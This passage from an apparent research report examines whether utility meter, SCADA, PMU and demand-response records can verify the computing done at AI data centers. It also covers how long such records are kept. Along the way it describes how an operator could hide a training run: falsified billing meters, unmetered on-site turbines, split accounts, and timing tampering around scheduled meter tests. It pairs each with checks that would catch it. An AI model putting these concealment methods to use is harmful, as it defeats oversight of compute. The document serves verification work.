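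On May 1 and May 3, 2025, the cluster had to cut its power by 25% during the expected peak on a local utility's grid. It had to reduce its load within 15 minutes, hold the reduction for three hours and return within another 15 minutes, without going above its earlier level. It met these requirements both times. In a third test, based on a 2020 emergency in California, it cut its power by 15% and then by a further 10%.

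The researchers put each job in one of four tiers, according to how much average throughput its user could give up over three to six hours.

| Tier | Largest allowed loss of throughput | Examples from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Flex 0 | None | Inference |
| Flex 1 | 10% | Inference |
| Flex 2 | 25% | Fine-tuning, inference |
| Flex 3 | 50% | Training, fine-tuning, inference |

The software could cap the power of individual GPUs, pause jobs or give a job fewer GPUs. A "greedy" policy slowed the most flexible jobs first, to affect as few jobs as possible, while a "fair" policy spread the slowdown across jobs. The software chose its actions based on earlier measurements of how each job's speed changed with power. Its power predictions had a typical error of 4.5%.

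In one of the four job mixes, 26 of the 32 servers ran training and fine-tuning, and the other six ran inference that the software could not slow. If all the servers drew equal power, the 26 flexible ones had to cut their power by about 31% to reduce the total by 25%. In another mix, 14 servers ran inference at full speed, so the other 18 would have had to cut theirs by 44%.

Across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, every job stayed within its tier's limit, though a Flex 3 job could lose half its throughput and still pass. Power caps near the A100's usual 400 W maximum slowed jobs only modestly. Lower caps slowed them more, and intermediate caps slowed pretraining more than fine-tuning or inference. Pausing a training job also takes time because the job must save a checkpoint first. Colangelo and colleagues treat this delay as negligible for jobs that last days or weeks.

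The trial's 256 GPUs draw about 102 kW at 400 W each, so the 25% cut was at most about 26 kW, too little to notice at the delivery point of a large data center. The power figures also came from the GPUs' own sensors, which leave out cooling and the rest of the servers. In the Olmo 3 energy estimate given earlier, the chips accounted for about 48% of the data center's energy. If nothing else changed, a 25% cut in the power of such chips would lower the site's load by only about 12%.

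### Larger deployments

Later trials tested faster responses. In December 2025, a London cluster of 96 newer NVIDIA GPUs responded to 22 dispatch events over five days, according to EPRI. Emerald AI puts the cluster's power at about 130 kW and says the grid company sent targets without warning. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* reports that the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds in emergency tests with simulated workloads. In a separate demonstration, Emerald AI moved inference from Virginia to Chicago to reduce the load in Virginia.

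Commercial use began in 2026. SiliconANGLE reports that a California data center adjusted its entire load during a period of peak demand, but does not give the site's size or how much it cut. A much larger test is planned in Manassas, Virginia, at a 96 MW NVIDIA site that was due to open by the end of the year. Dominion and PJM are helping to run the tests, so the site could produce demand response records and high-resolution grid data.

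### A 100 MW site told to fall to 75 MW

Suppose a data center draws a steady 100 MW. At 4:00 p.m., the grid operator tells it to cut its load to 75 MW by 4:30 and stay there for three hours. Its load starts to fall at 4:10, reaches 75 MW at 4:25 and stays there until 7:30. It then rises to 98 MW over 15 minutes.

If the baseline is 100 MW, the site reduced its use by 25 MW × 3 h = 75 MWh over the required period. One-minute readings show that the load began to fall after ten minutes, at 1.7 MW a minute. A 15-minute revenue meter would record 24.7, 20.1 and then 18.8 MWh, instead of the usual 25. Those readings would confirm the reduction but not show exactly when it began or how fast the load fell.

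The response sets limits on three properties of the site:

- The flexible share was at least 25% at that time. It may have been higher, since nobody asked for more.
- The minimum load was no more than 75 MW.
- The site could respond fully within 25 minutes. It may be able to respond much faster, because an operator with 30 minutes' notice has no reason to hurry.

Deeper cuts on other days would narrow these limits. If the site fell only to 60 MW when told to drop to 50 MW, its minimum load might be 60 MW, or its software might have failed that day. An investigator would need the operator's explanation to know which. There may also be few events to compare, since PJM called only six load management events in the summer of 2025.

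Some of the measured reduction may not be a response to the instruction. If a job that used 10 MW was going to finish at 4:20 anyway, the instruction caused only 15 MW of the reduction. PJM tries to exclude such reductions for cryptocurrency mines. Its *Guidelines for Crypto Mining Facilities That Participate as Economic DR* (2026) allow payment only for hours when mining would have been profitable, because a mine would probably have shut down in the other hours without payment. A similar test for AI would require knowing the value of an hour of training, which is much harder to calculate than mining profit.

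Demand response data alone cannot show how the site shed the 25 MW. The table lists four ways it could have done so, and what PMU data from the delivery point might add if the site was also running a large synchronous training job.

| How the site sheds 25 MW | Effect on computing | What PMU data might show |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the power of the training job | The job slows down | A lower iteration frequency |
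| Pauses the training job | The job stops and later resumes from a checkpoint | The swing disappears and later returns |
| Moves inference to another site | Users still get answers | The training swing continues |
| Uses batteries or generators | None | The training swing continues, unless the batteries smooth it |

For example, if a power cap slowed training by 20%, an iteration frequency of 0.5 Hz would fall to 0.4 Hz. If the frequency fell just when the load did in several events, that would be good evidence that the swing came from flexible computing. It would not prove that the work was training, because an operator can slow other periodic work in the same way.

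Based on the Olmo figures, the chips in a 100 MW site use about 48 MW. To shed the load through computing alone, the site would have to cut the chips' power by 43% if cooling and other building overhead fell in proportion, or by 52% if nothing else changed.

PJM's cryptocurrency guidelines include methods for providers to calculate each tenant's share of the load reduction in a building with several tenants, with or without submeters. Providers do not have to send the tenant details to PJM.

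### Whether willingness to curtail identifies a workload

A data center's willingness to cut its load is not reliable evidence that it is training models. An operator can pause training and resume it later, whereas a chatbot's users expect answers at once, but some inference can also slow down. In the Phoenix trial, two job mixes were half training and half inference. In one, all the inference was in the Flex 0 tier, while in the other, all of it could slow down to some extent. The tiers reflected what users would tolerate, which depends on more than whether the work is training or inference.

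A data-center operator can also reduce its demand on the grid without interrupting computing jobs by running on-site generators. PJM's "emergency" demand response consists of sites with generators that may run only in a declared emergency.

Refusing to enroll is also ambiguous evidence of whether a site trains models. A three-hour event would reduce the 100 MW site's consumption by 75 MWh, or 0.03% of its energy over 90 days, so the site could take part even during a long training run. But a developer in a hurry to finish a model may not want any interruption, and an operator who wants to hide a run has a reason to avoid extra telemetry. If 30 of 100 large data centers mainly train models, and 60% of those and 30% of the others enroll, 18 of the 39 enrolled sites would be training sites. Knowing that a site had enrolled would then raise the probability that it mainly trains models from 30%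 to 46%, which is not enough to classify any one site.

The sites that do enroll are not typical. PJM (2024) reported that cryptocurrency mines accounted for nearly 90% of its economic demand response settlements. In February 2026, the customers enrolled in Dominion's zone could together cut 866 MW. That is 13% of the combined maximum load of the data centers in Loudoun and Prince William counties alone, and many of the customers were probably not data centers. AI companies are becoming more interested. Mughees and colleagues cite Google's announcement that it had signed 1 GW of data-center demand response. *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers* (Harder, 2026) reports that Google, NVIDIA and Emerald AI formed a coalition in September 2026. These companies have chosen to promote flexible computing, so their sites may respond better than others would.

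Compulsory curtailment would add records from operators who had avoided voluntary programs, though those with enough backup power could comply without slowing any jobs. In May 2026, the US Department of Energy allowed PJM to curtail data centers and other large customers during a heat wave (Zhang, 2026, *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts*). ERCOT is building a system to send curtailment instructions to certain large loads under Texas Senate Bill 6. The first version is for sites that share a grid connection with a power plant, and a later one will add sites with backup generation for at least half their load.

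## Can the customer's meter be trusted?

Demand response records, like the earlier estimates of computation, depend on the site's billing meter. The meter can understate the site's consumption by misreading the electricity that passes through it or by missing electricity that bypasses it. Utilities have good ways to catch a misreading as large as 10%. Electricity that bypasses the meter is a bigger problem, because a data center can legally run on its own turbines.

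### Who controls the meter

The "customer's meter" usually belongs to the utility. PG&E, for example, owns, installs, maintains and reads the meter. For customers that only consume power, it also owns the instrument transformers that feed the meter. The customer provides the supporting structure, conduits and cabinet. But Texas allows other companies to own some meters, and large customers in Britain can choose an accredited meter operator.

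A locked enclosure limits access to the equipment, and a broken or replaced numbered seal is evidence that someone opened it. ERCOT (2024) supplies uniquely numbered seals for the meters it reads itself and for their test switches. The utility holds the passwords for reprogramming these meters and may not give them to any market participant. When the utility reprograms a meter, it must send ERCOT the settings downloaded from the meter, which ERCOT can compare with the event log. The meter also checks its program and memory at least once a day and logs any failure.

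These rules do not cover most data centers, because their utilities normally read the meters. The utility is then responsible for the meter's security, and ERCOT does not validate the readings again.

Cryptography can protect a reading after it leaves the meter. In one common method, the meter attaches a short code to each reading:

tag = MAC(K, meter number, time interval, reading)

K is a secret key that only the meter and the utility's computer hold, and MAC (message authentication code) is a function whose output nobody can predict without the key. If someone changes 37.5 MWh to 33.75 MWh on the way to the utility, the tag no longer matches the reading. A digital signature uses two keys, a private one in the meter and a public one for checking, so an outside inspector could verify readings without being able to forge them. Neither method helps if the meter receives a false current or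 voltage, because it will still sign the resulting wrong reading. ERCOT's meter specification requires passwords of at least four characters but does not mention signed readings.

### Tests and backup meters

A technician tests a meter by comparing it with a more accurate reference instrument while both measure the same current and voltage. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Meter Testing* rule requires utilities to establish a permanent meter's accuracy before putting it into service. The table gives the rules for later tests, and its PJM intervals come from PJM (2016).

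| Equipment | Test interval | Error limit |
|---|---|---|
| Meters that ERCOT reads | Every year | 0.15%, or 0.3% when current lags voltage by 60° |
| Magnetic instrument transformers, ERCOT | No periodic test | 0.3% |
| Capacitor-based voltage transformers, ERCOT | About every five years | 0.3% |
| Billing meters, PJM | Every two years | 1% for the whole billing system |
| Control-room instruments, PJM | The owner decides | 5% for general telemetry |

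Testing the meter alone would not reveal a faulty instrument transformer, so ERCOT requires an annual check of the electrical load on each current transformer and a check of the wiring at least every three years. PJM's *Metering Task Force Final Proposal Report* (2016) would accept a stated accuracy that was either tested or calculated from the accuracies on the equipment's nameplates.

When a test finds an error, the contract determines how far back the correction goes. In one of Law Insider's *Testing of Metering Equipment Sample Clauses*, an error above 1% triggers a correction. If nobody knows when the error began, the correction covers half the time since the last test, up to nine months. The correction settles the amount owed but does not recover the site's true load in each interval.

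A backup meter can reveal a fault within a day. ERCOT requires one at power plants and at connections where power can flow both ways, but not at connections that only supply a load. If both meters use the same instrument transformers, they will share any transformer error.

PJM requires a similar comparison when a separate recorder supplies meter data. Its *Pulse Data Recorder (KYZ Pulses) Testing protocol* compares the recorder with the utility's interval meter over seven days and allows an average daily error of 2%, or 3 MW on a 150 MW site. But these recorders usually count pulses from the utility's own meter, so they would repeat its errors.

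### Electricity theft by cryptocurrency miners

Most reported electricity theft by computing loads involves cryptocurrency mining at small sites. The largest published total comes from Malaysia. The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025) reports that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, identified 13,827 premises that stole power for mining between 2020 and August 2025. The losses were at least 4.57 billion ringgit (about $1.1 billion).

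At an assumed price of 0.50 ringgit per kWh, that is about 9.1 million MWh, or an average of 184 MW over the period. The total is similar to the load of one large data center but averages only 13 kW per site.

According to DW, police raided suspected sites in a joint operation with energy regulators and anti-corruption authorities. The utility also began monitoring smart meters and built a database of suspects. Electricity theft has continued, and in Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026), the minister promises more enforcement nationwide.

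Fintech News Malaysia's *TNB Loses RM30 Million to Illegal Bitcoin Mining in Melaka* (2026) describes a raided site that cost the utility 8,000 ringgit a month and disrupted power to three nearby homes. At the same assumed price, the site used about 22 kW. Mugglehead, a trade publication, reports that Thai investigators broke up three mining networks in 2025 and seized more than 6,390 machines. If each machine drew 3 kW, together they used about 19 MW.

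A utility's meter can be accurate even when someone is stealing electricity. Blockworks' *Crypto miners keep stealing from this state power company* mentions a former school employee in Massachusetts who was accused in court documents of running a crypto mine in the school's crawl space. The alleged theft was worth more than $17,000. The school's meter could have recorded that electricity correctly while the school paid for it.

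A utility can look for theft on a local network by comparing the energy a transformer supplies with the total on its customers' meters. Many small customers and uncertain losses make this difficult. A large data center on its own high-voltage line is much easier to check.

### A 150 MW site that reports 135 MW

Suppose a data center draws a steady 150 MW at 230 kV, but its billing meter reads 10% low. Each 15-minute reading is 33.75 MWh instead of 37.5 MWh. Over 90 days, the record is short by 32,400 MWh. At the earlier rate of 1.35 kWh per H100-hour, the missing energy is enough for 24 million H100-hours, or about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of the chips' peak rate.

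The table compares the missing 15 MW with the errors of other instruments at the site. The combined error includes 0.7 MW for a billing meter that is working properly. The PMU row assumes 1% errors in both voltage and current, plus the errors of the instrument transformers.

| Measurement to compare with the billing meter | Its own error | Combined error | Missing 15 MW as a multiple of the combined error |
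|---|---|---|---|
| SCADA that meets PJM's guidelines for lines between areas | 1.0 MW | 1.2 MW | 12 |
| PMU | 2.2 MW | 2.3 MW | 6 |
| SCADA at PJM's limit for general telemetry | 7.5 MW | 7.5 MW | 2 |

With good SCADA data or a PMU, the utility could rule out ordinary instrument error. With only general telemetry, it would have reason to send a technician but could not be sure which reading was wrong.

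Comparing the two records over time can show when a discrepancy began. If the billing meter has read 99% of the SCADA figure for a year and then falls to 89%, something changed on the date of the drop. If the meter has been wrong since the site opened, there will be no such drop.

The utility can also measure the power entering the line at its own substation. Suppose the line is five miles long and has a resistance of 0.1 ohms per mile. At 150 MW, each conductor carries 377 A, so the loss is

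3I²R = 3 × 377² × 0.5 ≈ 0.2 MW

The utility would measure 150.2 MW entering the line while the billing meter showed 135 MW leaving it. The apparent loss would be 15.2 MW, which is about 70 times the expected loss and more than any working line of that length loses.

This comparison works best when the two measurements do not share instrument transformers. ERCOT's rules do not allow protective relays on the billing meter's current circuit, so a relay reading is a better check than one from a transducer on that circuit.

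The control room's state estimate could also expose a false SCADA reading, but utilities use it to run the grid, and their tolerances are wide. ERCOT's *State Estimator and Telemetry Standards* (2017) requires the estimated and measured power on high-voltage equipment to agree within 10 MW or 10% of the equipment's emergency rating, whichever is greater, in 99.5% of samples. On a line with an emergency rating of 400 MW, the limit is 40 MW, so a 15 MW difference would not trigger a repair. The estimate also does not normally use billing data, so to check a bill, an analyst would have to add up the estimated power over each interval and compare the totals with the bill.

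Smaller errors are harder to find. An under-reading of 1% on this site is 1.5 MW, enough to power about 1,100 H100s. Even with good SCADA data, an analyst could barely distinguish it from normal instrument error.

### Power from the site's own turbines

None of these comparisons will detect electricity that a site generates for itself. If a 150 MW site gets 15 MW from its own turbines, the billing meter, SCADA and a PMU at the delivery point will all correctly show 135 MW.

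That figure is the site's net consumption. Its total, or gross, consumption is

imports − exports + on-site generation + battery discharge − battery charging

xAI's two Colossus data centers near Memphis, Tennessee, show how large the difference can be. xAI is now part of SpaceX and trains its Grok models there. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, gives the capacity of each site's power supply.

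| Site | Grid supply | On-site generation | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 300 MW | About 198 MW | About 498 MW |
| Colossus 2 | None | About 1,300 MW | About 1,300 MW |

If everything ran at full capacity, the billing meter at Colossus 1 would not record 40% of the site's consumption. Across both sites, the grid would supply 17% of the total. Actual consumption is probably lower because operators usually install spare generators, but how much lower could not be determined from the utility's bill.

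Batteries mostly change when the meter records consumption. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* reports 150 MW of them at Colossus 1. Discharging them at full power for an hour would lower the billing reading by 150 MWh. The meter would record that energy later, plus a little more for losses, if the batteries recharged from the grid, but not if they recharged from the turbines.

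Gross metering would put a separate meter on each generator and battery. With billing-grade instruments, the uncertainty in Colossus 1's on-site generation would fall from as much as 198 MW to about 1 MW. An inspector would still have to check that every generator had a meter.

ERCOT already reads auxiliary meters at power plants to calculate net generation. At some battery sites where separate metering is not feasible, it lets owners use their own sensors to calculate the site's auxiliary load. A company officer must vouch for the calculation each year, and an independent engineer must confirm that it does not understate the load.

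Fuel records offer another check. A gas turbine that needs 10 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas per MWh would burn about 2 billion Btu an hour to produce 198 MW. Turbine efficiency varies with the model, load and weather, so an estimate from gas deliveries might be off by 10%, but that is easily accurate enough to tell 198 MW from 100 MW.

Outsiders can also look for running turbines. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Removes Gas Turbines From Memphis Data Center After Public Outcry* describes a dispute at Colossus 1, where some local leaders said only 15 turbines were operating. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which counted 20 more than the permit allowed, released thermal images that it said showed all of them in use. Such images can show which turbines are hot but not exactly how much power they produce.

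The generators may be in a different state from the computers. According to Scientific American, the main power site for Colossus 2 is in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the border from the data center in Tennessee. An investigator who asked only for Tennessee utility records would miss that site.

Splitting a load among separate accounts can also hide part of it. In Texas, a customer above 1 MW can divide its metered consumption among up to four accounts, each with its own retailer. The utility must check that the accounts add up to the master meter reading, but ERCOT does not receive that reading. To find the total load, an investigator would need data from every account and any supply from a second utility.

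This gap in coverage is likely to grow. Cleanview counts 59 US data centers that plan to build their own power supply. Their combined capacity is about 90 GW, more than a quarter of all planned capacity. SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that Google is installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines at a single campus.

Not all of these projects will go ahead as planned. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects, totaling about 10.6 GW, that would use on-site power as their main supply. It also reports that a New Mexico official rejected a gas pipeline for Oracle's 2.5 GW Project Jupiter, one of the largest planned campuses, and that the rejection could delay the project by years.

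### Bill avoidance and hidden computing

Utilities design their safeguards mainly to stop customers from avoiding a bill. At an assumed $60 per MWh, the missing 15 MW would be worth about $7.9 million a year. The 11,000 H100s it could power would cost about $275 million at $25,000 each. A company with that much equipment has little reason to risk its power supply for a yearly saving of 3% of the equipment's price.

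An operator hiding computation, by contrast, may be willing to pay for every MWh, so it can use legal on-site generation or describe a training run as inference. It also needs to conceal the run only while it lasts. If an operator falsified a meter for 90 days, one test at a random time each year would have about a 25% chance of falling within that period. ERCOT tests meters in the same month each year, so an operator could plan around the tests. Unannounced tests and continuous comparison with SCADA would be more useful for oversight.

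| Who wants a false record | What they want it to show | Checks that could still work |
|---|---|---|
| A customer avoiding a bill | Less energy, for as long as possible | Seals, event logs, accuracy tests and SCADA |
| An operator hiding computation | A smaller or less suspicious load during the run | The same checks, plus meters on generators and fuel records |
| A utility cooperating with the operator | Records that agree with one another | Other companies' measurements, the inspector's own meters and whistleblowers |

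A cooperating utility is the hardest case, because the same company owns the billing meter, tests it, holds the passwords and runs the SCADA system. It could make all its records agree. The grid operator would still have readings from the lines that connect the utility to its neighbors, so the missing power would appear as extra losses inside the utility's area. For a utility with a 5,000 MW load and losses of 2%, 15 MW of missing power would raise losses from 100 to 115 MW, which would be easy to overlook.

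Cooperation is a particular concern for international agreements because many governments own their country's main utility or can give it orders. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) look for methods that would work even against a state determined to hide a violation. One proposal is to put power meters and other sensors, inspected by both sides, inside data centers. Trusted computers would then rerun parts of the declared work and check whether the declared work as a whole accounts for the total computation expected at the site.

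This approach requires tamper-proof enclosures and better models of how much power each workload should use. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could probably get around such sensors until there is substantial further research. Whistleblower programs could start sooner, and falsifying a utility's records would probably involve more potential whistleblowers than falsifying one site's. Even a perfect set of meters would cover only known data centers, so Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden ones as a separate task.

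## Who holds the records and for how long

Billing-meter data can be compared with SCADA or PMU data only while both records still exist. Billing data usually last for years, as do many SCADA readings. The PMU and waveform data that could show a training run's power swings may last only days or weeks unless a utility decides to keep them longer.

### Who creates each record and who gets a copy

The table shows who normally holds each kind of record in PJM's area. Companies often reduce detail when they pass data on.

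| Record | Who creates it | Who gets a copy, and in what detail |
|---|---|---|
| Interval data | The utility that reads the meter | The customer, often at full detail; PJM, as hourly energy, usually totaled by electricity supplier |
| SCADA history | The utility or transmission owner | PJM, every 2–10 seconds |
| PMU data | The transmission owner | PJM, at 30 reports a second |
| Waveform files | The transmission owner | PJM, NERC or NERC's regional organization, on request |
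| Event reports | The utility, PJM or NERC | The public, usually without customers' names |
| Demand response data | The site and its curtailment service provider | PJM, as meter data for the hours or minutes around each event |

PMU data lose detail on the way to PJM even if the reporting rate stays the same. PJM asks for positive-sequence values, which combine the three phases into one voltage and one current. An analyst can still calculate the total power of a balanced load from these, but cannot tell whether one phase differed from the others.

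Many sites have no PMU data to pass on. PJM requires PMUs only for new transmission projects proposed since June 2021, and only at substations where several lines meet. PJM does not count lines that end at a single customer, so a campus on its own dedicated line may fall outside the rule.

SCADA copies can contain values that no instrument measured. If the link to PJM fails, the transmission owner must update its main readings at least every 30 minutes, by data file or by hand. A load that looks constant for half an hour may therefore be one hand-entered number. Each value has a quality code that marks such cases, but later analysts can use the code only if the archive keeps it.

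PJM supplies past control-room data on request to transmission owners and neighboring grid operators. Its list of recipients does not include electricity suppliers or their customers.

### Legal minimums

The main federal rule on how long electric utilities must keep records is Part 125 of the energy regulations, *Preservation of Records of Public Utilities and Licensees* (eCFR, July 2026 version). It requires utilities under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to keep demand-meter records for at least one year, and substation logs and system operators' daily logs for at least three.

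Much of the schedule's wording dates from the era of paper charts and "record cards," and it does not name SCADA histories, phasor data or waveform files. A utility may destroy unlisted records at any time, unless they replace a listed record. If a utility has stopped writing substation logs and relies on its SCADA archive instead, the three-year minimum probably applies to the archive. FERC's *Preservation of Records of Public Utilities and Licensees, Natural Gas Companies* (2000), the last major revision, describes its purpose as updating, reducing and clarifying the requirements.

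States can require more. Virginia Administrative Code's *Regulations to govern the preservation of records*, in force since 1985, requires utilities to keep meter reading sheets for two years, customers' ledgers for three years and interruption logs for six years. A load transfer may not appear in an interruption log, because the utility's supply never failed. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Preservation and Destruction of Records* applies the federal schedule to the state's electric companies, except for a longer period for the minutes of board and shareholder meetings.

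The minimum for disturbance recordings is much shorter. NERC's standard PRC-002-5, which Coordonnateur de la fiabilité's *Normes de fiabilité et leur annexe Québec* (2026) reproduces for use in Quebec, requires owners to be able to retrieve data for ten calendar days, including the day of the recording. They then have 30 days to answer a request. A separate NERC standard sets 20 days for solar, wind and battery plants, according to EPRI's *IEEE 2800 versus PRC-028* (2024).

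The ten-day rule also covers few places. For continuous recording at 30 readings a second, the standard lists large generators, direct-current links and parts of the network with stability or voltage problems, but not large loads. It also requires at least one monitored element, such as a line or transformer, for every 3,000 MW of peak demand. At PJM's 2014 peak figure of 163,000 MW, the minimum is about 55 elements on a grid with some 6,000 substations. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard PRC-002-5* (2023) confirms that fault recording is not necessary at every bus either.

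Where the standard does apply, several owners may have equipment in one substation. WECC, which enforces NERC's standards in the western grid, treats this as a compliance risk. Its *PRC-002-5 Controls Guidance and Compliance Failure Points* suggests that companies check whether each owner knows what it has to record.

### What auditors can ask for

Under PRC-002-5, owners must also keep evidence of compliance for three years, or five for some requirements. That evidence can be a device specification, a station drawing or a settings file, so the rule does not guarantee a three-year archive of grid data. An owner could erase a recording on the eleventh day and still pass an audit two years later by showing that its recorder could make one.

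According to an early NERC bulletin (2009), audits typically covered three or six years, but some standards had shorter retention periods because the volume of data would have been a burden.

### What companies actually keep

The clearest public account of how long an RTO keeps its records is Keyser's *The Value of the PI System at PJM Interconnection* (2014). It reported that PJM kept SCADA readings, state estimates and market data for seven years but phasor data for only 90 days. PJM then had 360 PMUs in 90 substations, which produced about 1 TB a month, so 90 days of data took up about 3 TB and seven years would have taken 84 TB. Storage is far cheaper now, so PJM may have extended the 90 days, but it also has more PMUs.

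PJM's current manual requires records from billing meters used in transactions with PJM to be kept for seven years. This probably includes meter data for demand response payments, although PJM sets the detailed metering rules for demand response in a separate manual. A data center's ordinary retail meter does not clearly fall under the seven-year rule, because it measures a transaction between the site and its utility.

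PJM also asks some power plants to keep their own phasor data. Its connection agreement sets a minimum of 30 days of local storage (PJM, 2016), and its *Synchrophasor Technical Guidelines Package for Generation Interconnection* recommends 90 days. Both documents apply to generators, so neither covers a site that only consumes power.

Dominion Energy keeps data for much longer. Its year-long study of one data center was possible because the company still had phasor data from when the site first received power. The investigation began in July 2025, so under a 90-day policy most of that data would have been deleted. As Mishra and colleagues describe, fault recorders sample the waveform 4,800 times a second and reduce this to 960 before calculating phasors. The PredictiveGrid platform then stores the phasors at several levels of detail, so an engineer can scan a year of coarse data and look more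 closely at selected days.

Records kept for a long time may still be hard to use. *Archiving Energy Utility Transmission Synchrophasor Data in the PI System*, by Biddappa and Brancaccio, describes a two-year project at PG&E to copy phasor data from the utility's operations network to its corporate network. Before the project, only a few people could access the data.

### How archived data lose detail

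The simplest way to lose records is for the device to overwrite them. ERCOT's rules allow a meter to overwrite its oldest readings after 45 days. Once it does, the only copy may be the one in the utility's database. Waveform files are at greater risk because they often have no second copy until an engineer collects them.

Downsampling keeps data for the whole period but at a lower resolution. The table shows how a smooth 12 MW swing at 0.4 Hz, a plausible frequency for training, appears in an archive that keeps only averages.

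| Data kept | Size of the swing | Apparent frequency | What an analyst can no longer find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 phasors a second | 12 MW | 0.4 Hz | The exact shape of a fault, and whether some fast oscillations appear at false frequencies |
| One-second averages | 9.1 MW | 0.4 Hz | The true frequency of anything above 0.5 Hz, including the swing's harmonics |
| Four-second averages | 2.3 MW | 0.1 Hz (false) | The iteration frequency |
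| One-minute averages | Less than 0.2 MW | None | Whether the power was swinging at all |

An archive that also kept the highest and lowest reading in each minute would preserve the size of the swing, though not its frequency.

Coarse data were enough for Dominion's study of slow load cycles but could not have shown its 14.7 Hz oscillation in 2022. A utility that deleted its full-rate data could not investigate such an oscillation later.

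Compression can flatten small swings, much as a SCADA deadband does. Some archive software skips any reading that lies close to a straight line between its neighbors, so a training swing smaller than the software's tolerance disappears, while the larger drop from a crashed job remains. An analyst who did not know the tolerance could take the flat line as proof that the site was not training. Lossless compression avoids this problem because it preserves every value.

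Removing names can make a record useless for studying a particular site even when the measurements are intact. *FOA 1861 Data Curation Overview* (Banning, Follum and Andersen, 2021) describes how a national laboratory combined PMU data from several transmission operators for research and anonymized the data before distributing them. A researcher who found a 0.4 Hz swing therefore could not look up which substation it came from.

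### An inquiry 18 months later

Suppose a campus in Virginia trained a model from March through May 2025. It drew a steady 150 MW, with 90 MW through a substation called North and 60 MW through one called South. On December 1, 2026, someone asks the utility and PJM what records they have.

| Record | Does it probably survive? | Who would have it |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly bills | Yes, since Virginia's minimum for customers' ledgers is three years | The utility and the customer |
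| 15-minute readings | Probably, since the oldest are 21 months old and Virginia's minimum for meter readings is two years | The utility, and perhaps the customer |
| SCADA history | Probably, if PJM received the readings and still keeps them for seven years | PJM, and perhaps the utility |
| PMU data | Not at PJM under a 90-day policy, but possibly at a utility with an archive like Dominion's | The utility |
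| Waveform files | Only if a fault occurred and someone saved the recording | The utility, PJM or NERC |
| Demand response data | Probably, if the site took part in an event | PJM and the provider |

The second row depends on how the utility interprets a rule from 1985. Virginia's schedule lists "meter reading sheets" but not digital interval data, though a record that replaces a listed one must be kept for as long. If the utility treats the interval data as a replacement for the sheets, the two-year minimum applies, and it could begin deleting the run's readings in March 2027 and finish by June. If it treats the readings as demand-meter records, the one-year minimum has already passed.

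The federal rules require a utility to keep all relevant records while it is involved in a lawsuit, complaint or government proceeding. If the campus had been part of a load-transfer investigation in spring 2025, for example, waveform files from that period might still exist.

The records most likely to survive would therefore show the run's energy use and interruptions, but not its iteration frequency. Determining that would require the utility's PMU data.

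### Matching meters, substations and clocks

The surviving records will probably use different names for the same place. The bill has an account number and a meter number, and the account may be in a landlord's name. The SCADA archive has a point ID, and the transmission owner's drawings have a substation name, which may have changed since.

Some of the documents that connect these names last longer than the measurements. Virginia requires utilities to keep a meter's history for the life of the meter, so an investigator can check whether the meter was replaced during or after the run. The federal schedule requires utilities to keep maps and diagrams of their facilities until they retire the equipment. For SCADA, PJM members provide a file that lists each point ID with its station, voltage level and equipment name. They should update it at least every six months, so by December 2026 at least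 three newer versions would have followed the one in use during the run. The investigator needs the old version because a point ID may since have moved to another line.

Energy totals can be used to check the match. At 90 MW, North's SCADA readings should add up to 22.5 MWh in each 15-minute interval, and at 60 MW, South's should add up to 15 MWh. If a billing meter agrees with one set of totals to within a percent or two for three months, and dips at the same times, it almost certainly measures the same supply.

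An investigator has to add the loads at the two substations before interpreting a change in either one. Like the data center in Dominion's study, this campus could move demand between its supplies. If it moved 30 MW from North to South in April, North would fall from 90 to 60 MW and South would rise from 60 to 90 MW. An investigator with only North's records might conclude that a third of the job had stopped, although the campus total would still be 150 MW.

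Timestamps are the last source of error. If the billing data use local time and the SCADA archive uses UTC, subtracting five hours from every SCADA timestamp would put the last 12 weeks of the run off by an hour, because Virginia went from five hours behind UTC to four on March 9, 2025. The clock change also removes four intervals, so a complete billing record for the three months has 8,828 readings instead of 8,832. Even with the right time zone, the records may be 15 minutes apart if one system labels an interval by its start and the other by its end.

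Disturbance recorders are much better synchronized, since PRC-002-5 requires their clocks to be within two milliseconds of UTC. A two-millisecond error is less than a third of a degree of a 0.4 Hz power swing, but it is 43 degrees of the 60 Hz voltage wave, which is too much for comparing voltage angles between North and South. Mishra and colleagues had a similar problem with clock errors in Dominion's data, so they used voltage magnitude instead.

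When nobody knows how a system kept time, interruptions in the job can help align its records with the others. A crash that cut the load at both substations should appear in all the surviving records, and the time shift that lines up a dozen such drops is probably the difference between the clocks.
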